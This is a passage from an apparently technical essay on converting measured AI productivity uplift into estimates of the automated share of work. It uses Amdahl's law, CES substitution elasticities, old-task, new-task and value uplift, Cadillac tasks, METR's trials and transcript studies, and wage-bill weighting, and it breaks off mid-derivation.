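Time-use studies can misestimate h, the share of work that has to stay human, because they measure how long tasks took, which may be longer than necessary. Suppose observers follow a doctor for a week and find that a quarter of the time goes on seeing patients and the rest on records and other desk work. If only seeing patients has to stay human, the limit appears to be 4x. But if some appointments could have been half as long without harming anyone, the true h might be 15%, for a limit of nearly 7x. The clinic might also be able to stop producing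 some of its records. That saving would need no AI, so a forecaster who credits AI with it will overstate what AI contributes.

We can infer even less about h from legal requirements. A rule that a lawyer must sign every contract keeps one step human, but signing might take a minute of a job that used to take three hours. The value of h depends far more on whether the lawyer also has to read the contract than on the signature.

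METR's simplified model has no fixed human share. Its f approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so h keeps shrinking as AI improves. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues for a more persistent human share. It treats a task as a long series of decisions, some of them novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. A person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output and correct the errors, and the effort each of these takes grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better AI lowers the effort per decision, but the total stays proportional to the task's size until the AI needs no human input.

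In one of Liang's simulations, 10% of decisions are novel, and the AI gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. Checking takes 0.05 units of human effort per decision, and correcting each error takes two units. Total human effort comes to 0.38 units per decision. If a person working without AI would spend one unit on each decision, the uplift is about 2.7x, below the 10x limit that the 10% novel share might suggest. When 80% of decisions are novel, the effort rises to 1.99 units, about twice what the person would spend without AI.

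Liang chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so they aren't evidence about any real job. The simulations show that the human share depends on the AI as well as the task. When 30% of decisions are novel, a more accurate AI that catches most of its own errors cuts human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36. Liang also acknowledges that the prediction of proportional effort could fail. An AI that learned during a task what its user wanted would need less and less instruction, and automated tests can replace much of the human checking where correctness is easy to define.

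Records of individual tasks could reveal more about how much work AI has automated than any further estimate of overall uplift. For each task, researchers would need to know how much human time it took before AI and how much it takes now, including instructions, checks and corrections. If ten four-hour tasks now take 20 hours of human time in total, the records would show whether five of them no longer take any human time or all ten take two hours each.

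Repeating the measurement with each new generation of AI would provide evidence about h. If the human time on a task falls from four hours to two, one and then 30 minutes, there is no sign yet of a minimum. If it falls from four hours to 70 minutes and stays there through two better models, some part of the task is probably hard to automate, or the organisation has kept a procedure it could change. Comparing organisations would help separate those explanations. If one clinic resolves the same kind of case with eight minutes of a doctor's time and the others use 20, the work requires at most eight.

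METR's transcript study comes closest to such records, but it leaves out work done without AI, and it uses a model's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. METR compared 34 of those estimates with human ones. They typically agreed to within a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually longer. If a task has an estimated speedup of 4x and the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true speedup is between 2x and 8x, and AI removed between 50% and 88% of the human time.

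## How substitution between tasks changes the answer

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks. When AI doubles the engineer's coding speed, a full day at that mix yields a third more documents and a third more pull requests than the old four of each. But the engineer might prefer to write twice as much code and the same four documents. Whether that day is worth more than the fixed-mix day depends on how well the extra code makes up for the fewer documents.

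### One formula for both conversions

Economists represent this trade-off with a *constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function*, which calculates output from the amounts of several inputs. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily more of one input makes up for less of another. Kwa gives butter and margarine as an example of substitutes, for which σ is high, and left and right shoes as an example of strong complements. An extra left shoe is useless without a right one, so σ for shoes is 0.

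For a job with two kinds of task, the function is

Y = [a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x is the amount of work done on the tasks AI speeds up and y is the amount done on the others, each as a multiple of its pre-AI amount. Output, Y, was therefore 1 before AI. The weight a is the share of pre-AI hours spent on the tasks AI speeds up.

If AI makes the affected tasks g times as fast, a worker who wants the most output will change how much time they get. Their new share of the working day is

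c = a·g^(σ−1) / (a·g^(σ−1) + 1 − a)

When σ is below 1, the worker moves time away from the faster tasks, because the slower ones now hold up the job. When σ is above 1, the worker moves time towards them. Putting the new hours back into the production function gives the uplift:

U = [a·g^(σ−1) + (1 − a)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 the exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At exactly σ = 1 it would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the uplift approaches

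U = g^a

When σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the two effects cancel and the worker's division of time stays the same. The two most common ways of converting a speedup are therefore the same formula with different values of σ. At σ = 2, the formula gives the arithmetic average of the speedups, weighted by the hours spent on each task before the speedup.

The table applies the formula to the engineer's eight-hour day.

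| σ | Hours on code | Pull requests | Documents | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.33x |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 1.37x |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.41x |
| 2 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 1.5x |

The choice of σ makes little difference here because a doubling is a modest speedup. If AI made coding ten times as fast, the uplift would be 1.8x at σ = 0, 3.2x at σ = 1 and 5.5x at σ = 2.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out a more general model in which a person chooses how much of each task to do within a fixed amount of time. The paper shows that the main definitions of a gain in value agree if doing twice as much of every task doubles the total value, as it does with the CES function. It also shows that Hulten's theorem, a common shortcut in macroeconomics, amounts to assuming that people do 1% more of a task when each unit of it takes 1% less time. Time spent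 on the task then stays constant, as it does at σ = 1.

### Solving for the share

Rearranging the uplift formula gives the affected share:

a = (U^(σ−1) − 1)/(g^(σ−1) − 1)

At σ = 1 this becomes a = ln U/ln g. Suppose a team produces twice as much as before AI and, according to its logs, AI makes the affected tasks ten times as fast.

| σ | Affected share of old hours | Share of current hours on those tasks |
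|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 11% | 56% |

The same two measurements fit an affected share of 11% or 56%, depending on σ. The share falls as σ rises because the team gains more from doing extra work of the kind AI speeds up, so output can double even if AI affects less of the old work.

These shares assume that U measures the value of what the team produces when it can change its mix of work. A trial that times people on a fixed set of tasks doesn't measure this. The developers in METR's 2025 trial couldn't choose different tasks in response to faster coding, so Amdahl's law is the right conversion for that trial whatever the value of σ. Most experiments have this limitation. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models a job as a CES function but keeps its tasks and the workers' skills fixed, because researchers usually run automation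 experiments that way.

Confusing the two kinds of uplift can lead to large errors. At σ = 1, AI saves 90% of the time on tasks that took 30% of the team's old hours, or 27% of the total. Putting the team's doubled output into 1 − 1/U would give 50%.

### When tasks need no human time

If AI takes over the affected tasks completely, g is infinite. For σ below 1, g^(σ−1) is then zero, and the formula and its inverse become

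U = (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

f = 1 − U^(σ−1)

At σ = 0 the second line is the earlier formula, 1 − 1/U. People still have to do the other tasks, which limits output, but the limit rises quickly with σ. Automating half of the old hours gives an uplift of 2x at σ = 0, 2.7x at σ = 0.3, 4x at σ = 0.5 and 1,024x at σ = 0.9. An uplift of 2x implies an automated share of 50%, 38%, 29% and 7% at those same values of σ.

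At σ = 1 or above, there is no ceiling. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), each doubling of one task's output raises total output by the same percentage, and a task that needs no human time can double without limit. Automating even 1% of the work would make output infinite, so the inversion fails because no finite uplift is compatible with an automated share above zero. A forecaster using σ = 1 has to assume that every task still takes some human time, or add another limit, such as the computing power available to run the AI.

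Ordinary software is some evidence that σ is below 1 for at least some tasks. Compilers translate code into processor instructions with no human time, yet software companies don't produce infinite output. Translating the same program again adds nothing, and the company still needs someone to decide what the program should do.

### The weak-link argument

Many economists expect σ to be below 1 because they think of production as a chain with weak links. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. If one of ten tasks ruins half the units, the firm loses half its output however well it does the other nine.

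In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb use this theory to model jobs as bundles of tasks. In their model, automating one task changes how much the firm would gain from automating another, and the firm sometimes does best by automating several tasks together or none. Adding up the gains from automating each task alone can therefore give the wrong total.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) extends the argument to whole economies. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive, but their share of GDP often fell, while the share of slower-improving services rose. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If this pattern continues, growth will depend mostly on the essential work that is hardest to improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of research, where a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but people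 still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how strong this effect could be. Payments for cognitive work now make up a third of GDP. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by slightly less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. If AI did 95% of all tasks with infinite productivity, the same formula implies that GDP would be about 3.6 times as large.

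Their exponent is σ/(1 − σ), which is smaller than the 1/(1 − σ) in the uplift formula, because they assume that the people AI replaces don't move to the remaining two thirds of the work. If those freed resources moved and were just as effective there, GDP would rise by 78%. Whether people move matters as much as σ when converting an uplift to an automated share. At σ = 0.3, an uplift of 2x implies that AI has automated 38% of the work if people move to other tasks and 80% if they don't. An engineer can switch from code to documents the same afternoon, but an accountant would need much longer to become an electrician.

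The weak-link argument can hold even if some tasks that stay human don't hold back growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In his account, if AI can do all valuable work, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human, but growth comes from adding computing power. A forecast that uses one σ for every task can't separate the two kinds of work, so it could wrongly imply that live theatre limits the supply of medicine.

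### Evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to test how much weak links matter. They had a version of ChatGPT list tasks that have been essential in each part of the US economy since at least 1950, then judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They combined these shares with official data on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain.

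In their model, moving a task from people to machines doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later, as the machines improve. In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. A newly automated task therefore raises the automated share before it raises uplift, so a forecaster who infers the share from uplift will miss the most recent automation.

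Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. With σ at 0.3, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Better machines on the same tasks would soon have made little difference, because people would still have been doing the other two thirds of tasks. The loss would have been 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, meaning productivity would have fallen in the latter case.

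They use the falling price of computers to argue that σ is below 1. Computing power has become enormously cheaper, and firms use far more of it. If σ were above 1, firms would have increased their use so much that computers took a growing share of income. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. This is good evidence against easy substitution in the case of computers as a whole, though AI may do a wider range of tasks than earlier software did.

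The automated shares are the weakest part of the evidence because they come from a language model's judgments. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines improve in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The value of σ is also unsettled. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in the January 2026 version of the paper, calling it a common choice in research on tasks, but lowered it to 0.3 in March. The January version projected that accelerating growth would make people 19% richer after forty years than steady growth would, and the March version projects 13% by 2060.

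Critics mostly object to using the past as a guide to AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion, while firms have strong reasons to aim research at bottlenecks. He also doubts that parameters estimated from earlier decades will hold once AI does research. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest Jones scenario the post discusses.

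These objections are mainly about how fast the automated share will rise, and someone could accept them and still use σ = 0.3 to convert an uplift measured today. Jones and Tonetti themselves get explosive growth with that value. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income in their model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

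### Which value to use

Most published estimates of substitution compare workers with machines, but the conversion needs substitution between tasks, which can be very different. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), machines and people are perfect substitutes within any task that machines can do, whatever the value of σ between tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that estimates of substitution between workers and machines set an upper limit on σ, because they include the effect of firms moving tasks between the two. The estimates they cite run from 0.3 to 0.7.

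σ also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Writing a function and testing it are both necessary, so σ between them is close to 0. Two features that would each attract customers can partly replace each other, and σ between them may be well above 1. Kwa uses σ = 1 between coding and the rest of a researcher's work, but 0.5 between low-stakes and high-stakes code. A forecaster who takes g from transcripts of small coding tasks and σ from a study of whole industries therefore combines numbers that refer to different tasks.

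Firms can also change how tasks fit together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that group production steps into tasks and jobs, and derives from this a CES function for the whole economy with σ below 1. How firms organise work determines the function's parameters, so a reorganisation could change them. Because the derivation works for any σ below 1, it justifies the CES form but doesn't help in choosing a value for σ.

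Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that longer-run estimates tend to be higher because reorganisation takes time. Firms that suddenly have more workers than their equipment can support gain little at first, but later find methods that use the extra labour well. It adds that AI researchers who think quickly might find such methods in days or weeks. It also warns that typical estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while forecasts of AI research apply them to changes of many orders of magnitude.

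Forethought considers values of σ between 0.83 and 1 most likely for substitution between research labour and computing power, compared with the 0.7 that Epoch AI took from US manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour could speed up progress by at most 6x at 0.7 and 32x at 0.83. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this σ from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but the two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

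The long-run argument is a good reason not to use σ = 0 in a forecast covering several years, but a weaker reason to use σ = 1. Firms had more than two decades to reorganise around cheap computers, and the share of income going to computers still fell.

Researchers often assume σ = 1, probably in part because it is convenient. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, this assumption makes labour's share of a sector's costs equal to the share of tasks that machines haven't taken over, so no further conversion is needed. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), a model of how AI agents affect national income, also starts from σ = 1. Both papers check that the direction of key results holds at other values, but *Burning the Bridge* acknowledges that its check uses no empirical estimate of σ.

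| Model | σ | Tasks it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| METR's simplified timelines model | 0 | AI research tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 0.3 | Tasks across the US economy |
| Korinek and colleagues | 0.5 | Tasks across the US economy |
| Kwa, July 2026 | 1 | Coding and other research work |
| *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* | 1 | Tasks within a sector |
| *Burning the Bridge* | 1 | Tasks within a sector |

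For a particular workplace, records of how people spend their time would be better evidence than any of these assumptions. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and coding's share of working hours falls from 43% to 19%, σ is about 0.5. If the share stays at 43%, σ is 1. Kwa uses similar reasoning to infer from Anthropic's code output that σ between coding and other research work is at least 0.5. The method assumes that people divide their time to get the most done. Kwa acknowledges that engineers may now write more code partly because it has become more fun, which would make σ look higher than it is.

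## Speedup on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

When AI speeds up coding, engineers do a different mix of tasks. A speedup measured on the old mix differs from one measured on the new mix, and neither necessarily equals the increase in the value of the work. Cunningham and Whitfill define all three quantities and prove that, under certain conditions, the increase in value lies between the two speedups. Anyone converting an uplift into an automated share needs to know which of the three quantities was measured.

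### Definitions

*Old-task uplift* is how many times as fast people could do their pre-AI tasks with AI. *New-task uplift* is how many times as long their current tasks would take without AI. Current tasks include everything people choose to do knowing that AI is available, even work they still do by hand. *Value uplift* is the value of what people produce with AI divided by the value of what they produced before.

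Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours a task takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ the number of times a person does it in an old and a new day. Adding up over all tasks,

old-task uplift = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

new-task uplift = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

value uplift = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

where u is the value of a day's work.

In METR's example of the engineer whose coding speed AI doubles, old-task uplift is 1.33x. The engineer still spends half the day on documents and half on coding, so they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day instead of four of each. Without AI, that work would take 12 hours instead of 8, so new-task uplift is 1.5x.

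Value uplift depends on what the work is worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which is the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) with equal weights. Value then rises from √16 to √32, an uplift of 1.41x.

### Why value uplift lies between the other two

The proof relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of each task, producing 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests. That day would have been worth 1.33 times the old one. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so the chosen day must be worth at least as much, which puts value uplift at 1.33x or more.

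Before AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new list in eight hours, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests. That work would have been worth two thirds as much as the new day's. The engineer chose to do four of each instead, so the old day was worth at least two thirds of the new one, and value uplift is at most 1.5x.

Economists use the same reasoning to measure the cost of living, with prices in place of hours and a shopping basket in place of a task list. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket at old and new prices, and a Paasche index does the same for the new basket. Old-task uplift is the inverse of a Laspeyres index, and new-task uplift the inverse of a Paasche index. METR traces the inequalities to the economist A. A. Konüs, who showed in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between such indices.

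The two bounds can be far apart. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who bought no gold before saves nothing on their old basket. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold, their new basket would have cost about twice their income at the old prices.

The proof requires that people know how much AI speeds up each task and that they use their time to produce the most value. It also requires value to scale proportionally, so that doing twice as much of every task doubles the total. This last condition fails if, for example, a company needs one security audit a year and a second would be worth almost nothing.

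Without proportional scaling, Cunningham and Whitfill can still compare the hours needed to reach a given level of value with and without AI. In METR's example, the engineer needs 8 hours without AI and 5.66 with it to produce the old day's value, and 11.3 hours without AI and 8 with it to produce the new day's value. Both ratios are 1.41x here. When they differ, old-task uplift is a lower bound on the ratio for the old day's value, and new-task uplift is an upper bound on the ratio for the new day's value.

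### Converting each measure into a share

In a more extreme example from METR, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document takes one hour with or without AI. In ten hours, an engineer with the same value function would write five documents and one pull request without AI, and five of each with it. The table applies the formula from Amdahl's law, a = (1 − 1/U)/(1 − 1/g), to both examples.

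| Measure | Uplift when g = 2 | Share | Uplift when g = 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1.33x | 50% | 1.67x | 50% |
| Value | 1.41x | 59% | 2.24x | 69% |
| New tasks | 1.5x | 67% | 3x | 83% |

Only the top row gives the affected share as a share of pre-AI hours, and code took up half of the old day in both examples. The bottom row gives code's share of the new list of tasks, using the time each task took before AI. That is eight of 12 hours when g is 2, and 25 of 30 when g is 5. The earlier formula for converting current hours into pre-AI hours would also give 67% and 83%, because it assumes that the list of tasks hasn't changed.

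Value uplift includes the gain from changing the mix of tasks, so the 59% and 69% are not shares of any list of tasks. The Cobb-Douglas conversion, a = ln U/ln g, fits the value function in these examples and gives 50% for both 1.41x and 2.24x.

New-task uplift also has a conversion of its own. It is the average of the speedups, weighted by the hours people spend on each task now, so if c is the share of current time spent on the affected tasks,

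c = (U − 1)/(g − 1)

This gives 50% in both examples, which is correct because the engineer still spends half the day on code. All three measures can therefore lead to the right answer, but putting one measure into another's formula causes errors that grow with the speedup.

### Cadillac tasks

People would never have done some of the new tasks by hand. METR calls such tasks *Cadillac tasks* when people do them only because AI has made them quick and they add much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison with cutting the price of a Cadillac, a luxury car, to that of a Toyota. A buyer who would otherwise have bought the Toyota gets a better car, but gains less than the original difference in price.

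Suppose an engineer spends one hour of an eight-hour day using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The engineer wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI, and it is worth as much as an hour and a half of ordinary work. The other seven hours of work are the same as before.

| | Dashboard takes 40 hours by hand | Dashboard takes 400 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Old-task uplift | 1x | 1x |
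| Value uplift | 1.06x | 1.06x |
| New-task uplift | 5.9x | 51x |
| 1 − 1/U from new-task uplift | 83% | 98% |

New-task uplift has no upper limit here because it rises with the time the dashboard would have taken by hand, even though nobody would have spent that time. A forecaster who applied the short formula to it would conclude that AI had automated 83% or 98% of the engineer's work, although AI took over none of the old tasks.

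In an example from his own work, Cunningham supposes that he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours, so he appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. His old-task uplift is 1.01x and his new-task uplift is 2x. If he spent the same five minutes a day on literature reviews before he had ChatGPT, σ is 1, and the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a value uplift of only 1.05x.

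Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had also reduced the time needed to build such apps, but not enough for him to bother. He had built almost no personal software before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little to him relative to the time they would have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

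A task that nobody did before isn't necessarily a Cadillac task. A researcher might never have run a large simulation because it would have taken a year to program, even though the result was worth eleven months of work. If AI cuts the programming to a week, the gain in value is nearly as large as the new-task figure. The researcher's earlier choice not to run the simulation shows only that it was worth less than a year of work.

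### The tasks that trials cover

A randomised trial measures the speedup on old tasks if participants list the tasks they would have done without AI. METR's 2025 trial probably came close to this. METR says its developers did not seem to change which tasks they did in response to AI, so the gains in speed and in value were plausibly the same.

This was less true of the second trial, in which some developers told METR that they attempted different types of tasks now that they had coding agents. Random assignment can also affect which tasks developers list. If a job takes ten hours by hand and one hour with AI, and is equally likely to be assigned to either, it takes 5.5 hours on average. A developer might list it if it is worth six hours of work, although it wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. METR thinks that the tasks in both trials plausibly fall between the old list and the new one.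 Such a trial therefore doesn't cleanly measure uplift on either old or new tasks, even before accounting for the tasks that developers held back.

Trials with a set exercise, such as the web server that Peng and colleagues assigned, measure only the speedup on the task the researchers chose. Converting that speedup into a share of someone's work requires knowing how much of their working day they spend on similar tasks.

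### Time savings from transcripts

Records of AI use cover new tasks, but only those on which people used AI. METR studied its own staff's Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, using a method developed by Amy Deng. GPT-4o condensed each long transcript. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results by hand. The estimates excluded failed or abandoned requests and time spent setting up the agents.

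To estimate the time people actually spent, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, counting each period once even if someone was directing several agents. Dividing the first estimate by this one gives each person's time savings factor for the day. Someone who spends 20 minutes reading an agent's output without typing may add nothing to the estimate of time spent, which would make the factor too high.

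The seven people's average factors ranged from 2.1x to 11.6x, with a median of 3.9x. METR's main result, a range of about 1.5x to 13x, also includes the uncertainty in each person's figure. The person with the median factor used Claude Code for about two hours on a typical active day. If they worked at their old speed for the other six hours of an eight-hour day, their new-task uplift for the whole day was about 1.7x.

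Several things suggest that value uplift was lower still. METR cites an Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have been done, and the share was higher among the pull requests that METR checked. Staff also tend to do the tasks they specialise in, so they would have been faster without AI than the engineer GPT-5 was asked to imagine. When METR asked several staff how much time Claude Code had saved them on particular days, they all gave answers below the estimates from their transcripts.

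The largest factor for a single transcript was 196x. The user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and GPT-5 estimated the work would have taken 13 hours by hand. The transcript can't show whether, without the agent, the user would have spent 13 hours on it, tried three of the tools in an afternoon or picked one without testing any.

Epoch AI adapted the method to 7,524 pull requests in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an engineer would have needed to write each one without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 included work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The share of days with more than 12 hours' worth of work, measured the same way, rose from 15% to 25%.

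These data don't include the hours people actually worked, so they don't give an uplift directly. If a contributor worked eight hours on one of the 24-hour days, the new-task uplift for that day was at least 3x. The models' estimates of absolute time also varied, and for the typical pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

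### What survey respondents have in mind

A survey can measure any of the three, depending on how respondents understand the question. METR points out that people asked how much faster AI makes them could think of the tasks they would have done without it or the tasks they do now. It guesses that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys think of the tasks they do now.

In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR therefore asked separately about speed and value. One of the three value questions was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need as a replacement. The median answers to the value questions were between 1.4x and 2x, compared with 3x for speed. The short formula converts 3x into a share of 67% and the value answers into shares of 29% to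 50%.

The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, although METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. It had expected many cases like an academic using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes a tenth of the academic's week, new-task uplift is at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if the website hardly matters to their research.

The answers about value are also uncertain. Two of the value questions produced noticeably different answers, though METR had expected them to be roughly equivalent. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents gave at least two value answers of 10x or more. METR looked at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

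Anthropic's internal polls are weaker evidence. Staff rated themselves as about 12 times as productive with AI, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort. METR (2026) had earlier criticised the sample size and framing of another Anthropic staff survey.

Even if the new-task uplift really is 12x, the old-task uplift could be much smaller. Suppose staff spend half their time on tasks that AI makes 23 times as fast and the rest on tasks it doesn't affect. The new-task uplift is then 12x. If σ is 1, the value uplift is 4.8x and the old-task uplift is 1.9x. The short formula would convert these three uplifts into shares of 92%, 79% and 48%, and only the 48% is the share of old working hours that AI saves.

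### When the order reverses

The inequality can fail when people don't use their time to produce the most value. Suppose AI doubles the speed of writing documents and doesn't speed up coding, but the engineer spends seven hours of the day working with a coding agent because they enjoy it. They now produce two documents and seven pull requests in a day. That work would have taken nine hours without AI, so new-task uplift is 9/8, or 1.13x. The old tasks would take six hours with AI, so old-task uplift is still 1.33x. Under METR's value function, the new day is worth only 0.94 times as much as the old one.

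Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. Anyone who chose tasks based on the mistaken beliefs in METR's 2025 trial would have shifted time towards work that AI was slowing down. METR also mentions people who use AI on tasks where it doesn't yet help because they expect to get better at using it. That may be sensible, but it lowers new-task uplift today. Kwa says company policy and convenience may also keep people from dividing their time efficiently, and thinks the resulting errors probably grow as AI's speedups get larger.

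These cases matter most when the measured uplift is small, because a modest mistake in how people spend their time can then outweigh the gain. When the uplift is 10x or more, Cadillac tasks are more likely to cause error than a reversed inequality is.

### Which measure to convert

Old-task uplift, converted with Amdahl's law, is the best choice for estimating the share of pre-AI labour that has been automated. It excludes tasks that nobody used to do, so Cadillac tasks can't inflate it. But it becomes less informative as work changes, like any measure with a fixed baseline.

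Forecasters who want to know how much more people accomplish need value uplift, which METR considers materially closer to a researcher's contribution to AI progress than speed is. Converting value uplift into a share requires a value of σ. A model with σ = 0 assumes that people never change their mix of tasks, in which case all three measures would be equal. Because people do change it, putting value uplift into 1 − 1/U makes the model match current output but overstate the share of old work that AI has removed. Using old-task uplift gets that share right but makes the model understate output. In METR's extreme example, value uplift gives a share of 55% and old-task uplift gives 40%.

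Companies can often measure only new-task uplift, because their logs cover what people do now. A forecaster can treat it as an upper bound on value uplift or convert it to value uplift by assuming a value for σ. Suppose people now spend 10% of their time on tasks that AI makes five times as fast, which gives a new-task uplift of 1.4x. The table lists the value uplifts Cunningham calculates for this case, along with the affected shares of old hours implied by his formula.

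| σ | Value uplift | Affected share of old hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40x | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.26x | 20% |
| 1 | 1.17x | 10% |
| 2 | 1.09x | 2% |

Cunningham doubts that a single σ can describe tasks that now take far less time, because people may do little more of a task until it becomes quick enough and then do a great deal of it. He suggests measuring the response directly, either by asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or by adding an artificial delay to each AI task and seeing which ones people give up.

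A user might have AI do a task in five minutes that would take eight hours by hand, but drop the task if it took AI 15 minutes. The task is then worth less than 15 minutes of the user's time, but an estimate based on the transcript would count nearly eight hours saved.

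## Weighting tasks by hours and by pay

Automation can account for a large share of a firm's hours but a small share of its payroll. Suppose a law office employs a lawyer at $100 an hour and a clerk at $25 an hour, each for 40 hours a week. Automating all of the clerk's work would account for half of the office's hours but only $1,000 of its $5,000 weekly payroll.

| AI takes over | Share of hours | Share of pay |
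|---|---|---|
| Half of the clerk's hours | 25% | 10% |
| Half of the lawyer's hours | 25% | 40% |

A *wage-bill weight* is a task's share of total pay. Trials and time diaries produce shares of hours, while most estimates of AI's effect on GDP use shares of pay. A forecaster who uses the clerk's 25% share of hours in a formula that expects a share of pay will overstate the effect by a factor of 2.5.

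### Pay as a stand-in for value

Economists weight tasks by pay because a competitive employer keeps hiring until another hour of work brings in about as much as it costs. If a law office pays a lawyer four times as much per hour as a clerk, an hour of the lawyer's work is probably worth about four of the clerk's, but weighting by hours would count an hour of either equally.

Pay is a poor guide to value when employers have little competition. The only hospital in a town can pay nurses less than their work is worth to it, so wage-bill weights will understate the importance of nursing. These weights also exclude unpaid work. Korinek and colleagues similarly leave out AI's use in households because most household work lies outside GDP.

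Wages also reflect the value of one more hour of work, which can be far below the average value of an hour. Cleaners receive a small part of a hospital's payroll, but surgeons can't operate in dirty theatres. Wage-bill weights therefore work better for estimating the effect of a small improvement in cleaning than the effect of having no cleaning at all.

Weighting tasks by pay is also difficult in practice because official statistics record pay by occupation, not by task. Suppose the lawyer spends ten hours a week formatting and filing documents. At the lawyer's wage, that work is 20% of the office's wage bill. If AI takes it over and the lawyer fills the time with legal work, the office gains about $1,000 a week. But the office could have gained $750 of that without AI by paying a clerk $250 to do the same work. Weighting every task in an occupation by the same wage credits AI with the full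 $1,000.

### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem connects these weights to total productivity. It holds that a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by that gain times the activity's share of spending. Adding up over tasks,

total gain ≈ Σ (task's share of spending × gain on that task)

If the clerk's work becomes 1% more productive, the law office saves $10 of its $5,000, so its productivity rises by 0.2%. The office could use the $10 for more filing, more legal advice or anything else. In an efficient office, the last dollar is worth about the same in every use, so the choice hardly affects the total. The theorem can therefore be applied without knowing how easily one task substitutes for another.

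This argument breaks down for large gains. For a task with spending share s and speedup g, the CES formula from the discussion of substitution gives

ln U ≈ s·ln g + ½(σ − 1)·s(1 − s)·(ln g)²

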